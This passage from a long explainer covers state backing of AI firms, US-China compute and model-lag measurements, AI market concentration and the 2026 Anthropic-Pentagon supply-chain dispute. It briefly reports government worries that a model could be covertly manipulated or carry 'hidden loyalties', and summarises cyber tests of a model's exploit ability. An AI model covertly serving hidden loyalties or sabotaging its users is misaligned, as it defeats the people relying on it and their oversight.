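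The study was observational, and cities that spread their subsidies widely may also have had more honest officials. The method does control for differences between firms that stayed constant over the ten years. The benefits may also depend on the time and place. *Chinese government's corporate subsidies have had little effect on firms' productivity* covers later research, which found little benefit from the subsidies of the past 15 years.

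The most important limitation for AI, which Aghion and colleagues raise themselves, is that China's market was big enough for many manufacturers to reach an efficient size. Where only a very large firm can be efficient, dividing money among many firms could leave all of them too small. The researchers suggest that a smaller country can get around this by making its supported firms compete abroad, as South Korea did. A government with one AI lab could similarly make its support depend on sales to customers who are free to buy elsewhere.

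### Police contracts for facial recognition

Governments can also back firms by buying from them. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial-recognition AI and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these companies, 1,095 had at least one contract with the police or another security agency.

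Police contracts could give companies data as well as money. A company that analysed video from street cameras could train its software on a huge number of faces and then use that software in products for shops. To separate the value of the data from that of the money and connections, the economists compared companies whose first police contract came from an area with many cameras per person with those whose first contract came from an area with few.

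Over three years, the companies with access to more data released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a 20% increase on their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government, a 52% increase. The two groups had developed software at similar rates before their contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference. Even in areas with few cameras, companies' commercial output rose by nearly six products over the three years, though some of these companies might have grown anyway.

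In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether the facial-recognition AI that police in China bought to watch people helped them prevent unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Local police bought more of the software after quarters with more unrest, with purchases rising by about 0.2 standard deviations for each one-standard-deviation increase in unrest. The response was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38, when the economists counted only unrest they could attribute to local weather. Because police purchases can't affect the weather, this suggests that unrest led to the purchases rather than the reverse.

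The police bought AI in places where they had seen unrest, which made it harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest. The economists therefore looked at what happened when the weather was right for protest. Such weather still led to more unrest, but the effect was about a quarter smaller where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, and about half as large where they had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras. AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies had bought made no significant difference, so the result doesn't seem to come simply from places being richer or better run.

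The companies also benefited. Within two years of winning a first police contract from an area with recent unrest, they had produced about 49% more software, including more commercial software, and were three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts weren't measurably harmed.

These results have limits. The main estimate of AI's effect on unrest is only weakly significant, though some versions are stronger. Beraja and colleagues counted software releases, which is a poor measure of the products' quality. Facial recognition is also much narrower than a frontier AI system. The economists say they don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

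Even so, this is some of the best evidence that the same government support can both build an industry and strengthen the people in power. It also fits Forethought's argument that rulers will need fewer people. A year after buying facial-recognition AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

More than a thousand companies had contracts, but competition among them didn't protect the public here because they were all selling to the same security agencies. Spreading support among many firms may be good for productivity, as Aghion and colleagues found, without limiting what the government does with the products.

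Democracies also build industries by buying technology. Beraja and colleagues mention DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose work led to the internet. In a democracy, a court or legislature may be able to stop the police from using a product, but that protection comes from those institutions, not from how the government buys technology.

### Did antitrust help Japan or America?

American governments have sometimes sued their most successful companies rather than backing them as national champions. The results of those cases are central to the current debate over large technology firms.

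In 1972, Xerox had about 95% of the American market for plain-paper copiers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of using its patents to keep competitors out. Xerox settled in 1975 and agreed to license all its copier patents. Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), thinks the settlement was a disaster. ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) says it covered about 1,700 patents and also required Xerox to give Japanese competitors technical drawings and specifications. Within four years, Xerox's share of the American market had fallen below 14%.

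Atkinson tells a similar story about colour television in an essay for American Compass. He writes that the Justice Department made RCA, then the leading company, give its patents to American competitors for free. RCA relied on income from licences, so it sold licences to foreign firms instead, mostly in Japan. Atkinson believes RCA would otherwise have survived as a leading maker of televisions.

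Khan draws the opposite lesson from IBM and AT&T. In the 1970s, she says, Europe and Japan protected their champions while the US sued its own. The champions abroad fell behind, and the American lawsuits helped bring about the personal computer and the telecommunications revolution. She also points out that dominant firms may hold back their own inventions. A Kodak engineer built the first portable digital camera in the 1970s, but Kodak didn't rush to sell it, partly because film was so profitable.

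Good evidence supports part of her case. A 1956 settlement required AT&T's Bell System to license its existing patents for free, including those on the transistor. Gilbert (2019) quotes Intel co-founder Gordon Moore calling this "one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry." Innovation that built on Bell's patents rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. But it didn't rise in telecommunications equipment, where Bell still controlled the market.

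The IBM example is weaker. The government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982 without winning anything. The lawsuit may have made IBM more cautious with smaller competitors, but it is hard to show that the personal computer industry depended on it.

Economist Robin Mamrak's research on how the Xerox settlement affected innovation partly supports both sides. According to ProMarket's *How US Antitrust Enforcement Against Xerox Promoted Innovation by Japanese Competitors*, other companies patented more copier technology after the settlement, but the increase came only from Japanese firms. Atkinson is therefore right that Japanese firms took the opportunity. American customers also gained, because the Japanese companies developed small desktop copiers. In slides on the case, Mamrak (2023) quotes a description of their machines as "more reliable and lower-priced than those of Xerox."

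The Bell settlement helped American start-ups, but the Xerox settlement helped Canon and Minolta. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026) says that forced licensing works where patents are the main barrier and other companies are ready to use the technology. In copiers, the companies most ready to do so were Japanese. If the American government forced a frontier lab to share its technology with everyone, Chinese labs could likewise benefit most, provided they were the best placed to use it.

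That is a reason to be careful about forcing companies to share technology. Xerox and RCA lost ground after the government made them do this, not after it broke them up or stopped them from buying a competitor. Blocking a merger doesn't give technology to foreign firms. When the FTC sued to stop the chipmaker Nvidia from buying Arm, a British chip designer, it didn't make either company share its designs. Atkinson's examples therefore don't show that all antitrust enforcement helps rivals abroad, though it doesn't follow from Khan's that every remedy is safe.

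### Where AI might break the pattern

These cases are evidence about AI to the extent that the same causes apply there. Managers and officials will probably respond to subsidies, contracts and competitors in AI much as they did in cars and copiers, at least while people still run the companies. The history of state-backed firms is therefore a reasonable guide to premise 4. It suggests that state support works better when it makes firms compete, but it doesn't show how many frontier labs a country can afford.

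The history of technology leads is a less reliable guide to premise 2, because AI that did its own research would be new. Earlier technologies, such as bombs, did not design better versions of themselves. Machine tools helped people build better machine tools, but engineers still had to design them, and the improvements took decades.

AI also advances faster than earlier technologies did. If its capability kept doubling every four months, a four-year lead, as long as the American nuclear monopoly, would amount to 12 doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. No industrial power has had so large an advantage over another. But AI leads have recently lasted only months, and Slater's memory and Fuchs's spying suggest that secrets are hard to keep even when governments try.

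History may be least reliable as a guide to how AI will affect the distribution of power within a country. British industrial workers won the vote in 1867 and 1884, while Britain was still the leading industrial power. Historians disagree about why Parliament extended the vote, but the economy depended on these workers, and they could strike. If AI ends that dependence, Britain's experience gives little reason to expect that a country's technological lead will again come with more power for its people.

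## Measurements of who leads now, and by how much

To apply Sytsma's model or the history of the nuclear monopoly to AI, we need to know how large the lead is and how quickly followers close it. Researchers can now roughly estimate both. As of late 2026, American companies own most of the world's AI chips and have the best models. Chinese and open-weight models are around four to ten months behind on most tests.

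### Shares of computing power

By one widely used estimate, 90% of the compute for frontier AI is in the US and China. The figure comes from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched in April 2026. US and Chinese companies also made nearly all the top-ranked models on LMArena, a website where users vote on answers from anonymous models.

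The 90% figure comes from May 2025 data, so it is older than the index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the US then had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15%. Its *Geopolitics of AI* has a newer estimate, from October 2026, which uses customs records to trace where chips went. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead counts chips by the company that owns them.

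| What Epoch counted | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| AI compute since 2022 by the country where it ended up, October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

The October figures add up to 82%, but the methods differ too much for this to show a fall from 90%. The lowest figure for China's share, 5%, leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. Adding the middle estimate of 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock, would raise China's share to roughly 8%.

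Ownership figures also don't show how much compute each company uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, OpenAI mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Amazon and Google. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but divides it among its own lab, its other products and its cloud customers. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and the ownership figures count those chips under the companies that rent them out.

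The gap in spending is larger. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures exclude government money, which matters more in China. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Each of those budgets is more than ten times China's private AI investment, although they also cover things other than AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

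### Scores and months

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within about a week. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had given Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Epoch's estimates for a model can therefore change by a couple of points, which is often as much as the gap between the top companies.

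The leader also depends on the task. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but thought it was bad at software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

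No company has kept the top score for long in recent years. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. But Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the US. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

In scores that Epoch published around June 2026, the top models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, both at about 161.

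| Chinese model | Company | Release | Score | Months since an American model first scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | May 2026 | 153.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 149.7 | 8.5 |

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that the measured US lead in months depends on how Chinese models are matched to American ones. No American model has exactly the same score as the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. The American model with the next higher score came out five months before it, and the one with the next lower score came out six and a half months before it. Scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

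Open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have a similar range of lags.

| Test of open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| ECI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK government cyber tests, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
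| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, whose data and code are public. Developers can train their models on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The furniture and cyber lags come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the UK result comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

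*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives a four-month lag for May 2026, which is an average since January, and also expresses it as eight ECI points. At the usual 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months, so even one dataset can support two quite different lags.

Gaps expressed as percentages can mislead more than gaps expressed in months, because a small percentage can be a meaningful difference in capability. Eight ECI points are only 5% of a score of 160, but they are about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The 2.7% gap that the Stanford report found between the best American and Chinese models does not necessarily mean they are tied.

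### What the lead bought in July 2026

A lag in months doesn't show whether the leader can do anything important that the follower can't. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested this for cyberattacks. They studied Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026 with plans to publish its weights by the end of the month.

The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for steps along the way, such as crashing the browser. The last step is gaining the ability to run any code on the target. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never reached this step, while the most capable comparison models reached it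 on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | Not reported separately | 20 of 41 |
| ExploitBench score, with partial credit | 32% | 24% | Well above Kimi K3 |
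| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | Not reported | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

A difference of 0 against 20 out of 41 is far too large to be luck, but the assessment was preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They switched off the US models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so a customer using the ordinary versions might have got much less help. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network also had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

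The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation (training on another model's outputs) as a possible explanation for the gap. A model trained this way might learn to imitate the other model on common problems without learning to solve the hardest ones. If that happens often, ordinary tests will make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are.

The lead may not have lasted long. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox and Chrome are different targets, and a fix gives an attacker clues, so this doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 would have matched the American models in July. But an attacker with an open-weight model could now do something similar to what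 Kimi K3 had failed to do three months earlier. A government with the best closed models would have had those months to break into a rival's systems or repair its own.

### Chip controls and the lag

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The controls have clearly held back China's supply of chips. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028.

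Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei, and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would give Nvidia about 99 times as much compute, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

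Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese data centre subject to these limits. The Huawei site, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the US.

The controls' effect on the lag between models is much harder to determine. Chinese labs have stayed about seven months behind on average, with perhaps a tenth of American compute. Supporters of controls can argue that the lag would otherwise have disappeared, and opponents can argue that even a tenfold shortage of compute has kept Chinese labs only seven months behind. Nobody can observe what would have happened without controls. Chinese labs have also had ways around them, including smuggling, distillation and legal purchases of weaker chips.

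*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that Chinese customers faced no limit on renting even Nvidia's newest chips through the cloud, and that cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to them. China could therefore be using a much larger share of compute than it owns.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is too recent to have affected test scores. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to this computing power entirely.

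If Moonshot is right, slower releases alone would increase the average lag by about three months. When a lab releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. When it releases one every 12 months, the average age is six months. This assumes that each new model is as close to the frontier on its release day as before. With less compute it probably wouldn't be, so three months may be too low.

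The US could also undo much of this by selling chips to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the export controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI compute in 2026 than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### How concentrated is the market?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of companies' squared market shares, in percent. Aghion and colleagues subtracted the same kind of sum, with shares as fractions, from 1 to measure how evenly governments spread their support. One company with the whole market gives an HHI of 10,000, and ten equal companies give 1,000. Squaring makes large companies count for more. Since 2023 the US antitrust agencies have called a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

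*The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a December 2025 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, is a common source on business use of AI models. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The numbers are a year old, and Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic. Bias would affect the ranking more than the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. If Anthropic and OpenAI split their combined 67% equally, the HHI would fall only from about 2,770 to 2,690.

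| Shares | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | Google 25%, four other US companies 46% between them | About 1,150 to 1,700 |
| Business spending on language models, 2025 (Menlo's estimate) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | About 2,770 to 2,910 |
| AI compute by country, since 2022 | US 72%, China 10% | About 5,300 |

The first row is a range because its value depends on the split among Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It includes only the five largest owners, and the others would raise it slightly. In the second row, the higher figure assumes that a single company has the remaining 12%. The antitrust threshold applies to companies, so the last row is only a comparison, but it shows how much more concentrated AI is among countries than among companies.

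The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration at one point in time, so it can't distinguish a market where three companies keep swapping places from one where three companies have shut everyone else out. Scholars who agree on the shares still disagree about which of the two the AI market resembles.

### Can followers keep the market open?

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that the AI industry is already too concentrated and may become more so. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs very little, so a company with many customers can spread the cost of training over more people. Users also generate data that can improve the model, which attracts more users. On this view, an early lead could become impossible to overcome. Narechania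 and Sitaraman also worry about the markets for chips and cloud computing, on which AI labs depend.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two:

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

C is the cost of producing a quantity, and Q1 and Q2 are the parts of Q that two companies would produce. Goldstein and Salib use round figures for OpenAI: $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion a year to run it and $13 billion in revenue. By those figures, one company could serve the market for $6 billion, while two would need $7 billion between them because each has to train a model.

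AI therefore fits the textbook definition, at least if the two models are equally good. But Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that the duplication is small compared with the market. The $8 billion left after running costs would pay for eight training runs at those prices, or only one if a run cost $8 billion. Research, staff and failed experiments cost extra, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies are losing money.

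Goldstein and Salib argue that a company doesn't have to match the frontier to compete. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek reported that V3, a better model from late 2024, cost just over $5 million to train. That sum leaves out the research behind V3, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy the method. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months, which would cut it to an eighth in two years. Improving a model also takes ever larger increases in compute, so a follower can get close to the frontier for much less than the leader spent.

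Goldstein and Salib point out that labs have relied more on reinforcement learning since late 2024. In this method, a model practises problems with checkable answers and the lab strengthens whatever worked, so a lab needs good practice problems more than it needs data from millions of users. Google had the money, the chips and the key invention in 2017, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Prices have also fallen. A million tokens (pieces of text) of input cost $10 with o3 and $1.25 with the more capable GPT-5. Some temporary market power may be useful, because companies invest in new models partly to earn high profits before competitors copy those models.

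Their argument is persuasive about models but deliberately leaves out chips and cloud computing, where concentration is growing. The five largest American owners increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Followers can keep prices down only while they can buy compute, and a new lab may have to rent it from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which all develop their own models.

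The two sides make different predictions about several things that outsiders could measure. If Narechania and Sitaraman are right, the cost of a competitive training run should rise faster than AI revenue, and followers should fall further behind on private tests. Leaders should also be able to keep their prices up after an open-weight model matches their product. If Goldstein and Salib are right, prices should drop soon after a follower catches up, and business customers should switch. Falling prices alone wouldn't show which side is right, because a monopolist whose costs had dropped would cut prices too. Comparing profit margins on tasks that only the newest models can do with margins on older tasks would be more informative, but the labs rarely publish such figures.

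Even if followers keep the commercial market competitive, the leader may still have a strategic advantage. A company can wait six months for a cheaper chatbot, but an army defending its networks against a better model may not be able to wait. If AI progress speeds up, six months will also mean a larger gap in capability.

### Models that outsiders haven't tested

Nearly all these comparisons use models that companies have released. Labs finish a model before they release it, and the delay differs between labs. If the leader keeps a model to itself for longer than the follower does, the real lag is greater than the public one:

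Real lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose an open-weight model is released four months after a closed model of equal ability. If the leader had used its model internally for five months before release, and the follower released its own after one, the real lag is eight months. The release gap could also overstate the real lag, since a Chinese company or government could keep a model secret too.

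Tech Jack Solutions, summarising Epoch's analysis of May 2026, says the true gap may be larger than four months because closed labs have unreleased models. Release delays could also get longer, because labs have more reason to hold back a model that is good at cyberattacks and the voluntary government review of June 2026 could add as much as 30 days. A lab that used its best model mainly to speed up its own research might not want to release it at all.

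If the leading lab kept its best model internal, followers would find it harder to catch up because they couldn't distil it. The gap between public models might hardly change, since the leader would still release older or weaker models to earn money. Outsiders could see a close race while one lab, or one government with access to that lab, was far ahead. To rule this out, an inspector would have to test the best internal model at each leading lab on the same day and with the same private tests.

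## The US government and its AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the US government and American AI companies argued several times over who could decide what the companies' models were used for. Testing every lab's best model would show which company was ahead, but not who had this control. The dispute with the fullest public record was about two restrictions in a military contract.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

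US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin recounted this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her 27 August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit in the Northern District of California.

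Those two limits were policy, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It had handed over a finished copy of the model and couldn't see what military users typed, change the copy, or switch it off.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Better models might remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

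Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

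Amodei refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As written, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering customers' emails.

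OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* for the Associated Press. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that Lin describes. Whatever the terms were, Hegseth had been right when he told Anthropic that he had plenty of other vendors, and he didn't need its consent to get a frontier model.

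### The case for letting officials decide

Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which writes the laws that limit the military, but they did not elect Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief for the government in the case. In the institute's response to Lin's ruling, senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

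This argument doesn't depend on the government wanting to do either of the things Anthropic refused. Anthropic's limits might be sensible. But if suppliers can impose their own rules beyond what the law requires, the next company might refuse to help defend an ally its founder dislikes, and voters couldn't remove the founder.

The military also needs to know that its tools will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a missile attack might not have time for the call. Michael was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that media reports in the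 court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software.

There is little evidence for these two worries. The December conversation was about exceptions Anthropic was offering to make, and Lin found no sign that the company had asked for any other role in operations. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to how the contractor used Claude.

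The government's lawyers also argued, more generally, that a model is too large and opaque to inspect like hardware, so its buyer has to trust its maker. At a hearing in March, one of them, Eric Hamilton, said the government worried that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the military was doing (Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026)). Forethought's researchers raise a similar concern when they write about hidden loyalties. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque model, so its argument is a better reason to test every supplier's models than to exclude one supplier.

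### What "lawful" leaves out

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, drew a different lesson from the dispute. It wrote in March that Americans had to rely on a technology company's chief executive to protect their privacy, or at least to refuse to help the government violate it, because Congress hadn't acted. EFF doesn't think anyone's privacy should depend on a chief executive's decisions. A chief executive can change his mind or lose his job, and a government that is refused can go to a competitor, as the Pentagon did. EFF notes that 71% of American adults are concerned about how the government uses their data, and that most who have heard of AI have little or no trust in how companies use it.

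Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said in a statement that privacy law was "lagging decades behind" what the government can do with AI. For example, American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, although they generally need one to demand a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. An agency with a few hundred analysts can make only limited use of millions of such records. With AI, it could track everyone in them and argue that this was a lawful use.

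The government is right that elected officials should set the limits, but Congress is elected too, and the Pentagon's demand came only from the executive. A contract for "all lawful uses" lets the executive exploit every gap Congress has left in the law. If Congress passed a clear law on AI surveillance, Anthropic would have much less reason to insist on its own rule, and the government would be much more justified in rejecting that rule.

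The principle is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it is hard to see how it supports forbidding a boot-maker to use Claude.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
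| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Who has to pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early decision | Suspended, 26 March | Left in force, 8 April |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Lin's first ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, suspended the measures in her case while it continued. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could label an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. The government appealed a week later, on 2 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

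Lin's final ruling in August relied heavily on the government's own documents. The whole official justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after he wrote it, and a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic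 blacklist*).

The D.C. Circuit (2026) was more reluctant to interfere. In April it declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

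Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation in September. They read the 2018 law as covering the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it doesn't work when needed. Katsas wrote that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic's strongest technical point was that it couldn't switch off a model it had already delivered. The majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. On free speech, they found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

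Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She inferred from words such as "sabotage" in the statute that "manipulate" meant something deliberate and deceptive, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that, under the majority's reading, any supplier that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

That warning matters beyond Anthropic. Spreading military contracts among several labs gives each lab less power over the government, which can always turn to another. It also gives the public some protection from the government, but only if a lab can afford to refuse the government. Anthropic says the March designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. A smaller lab might not survive such a loss, and its executives would know this before negotiating.

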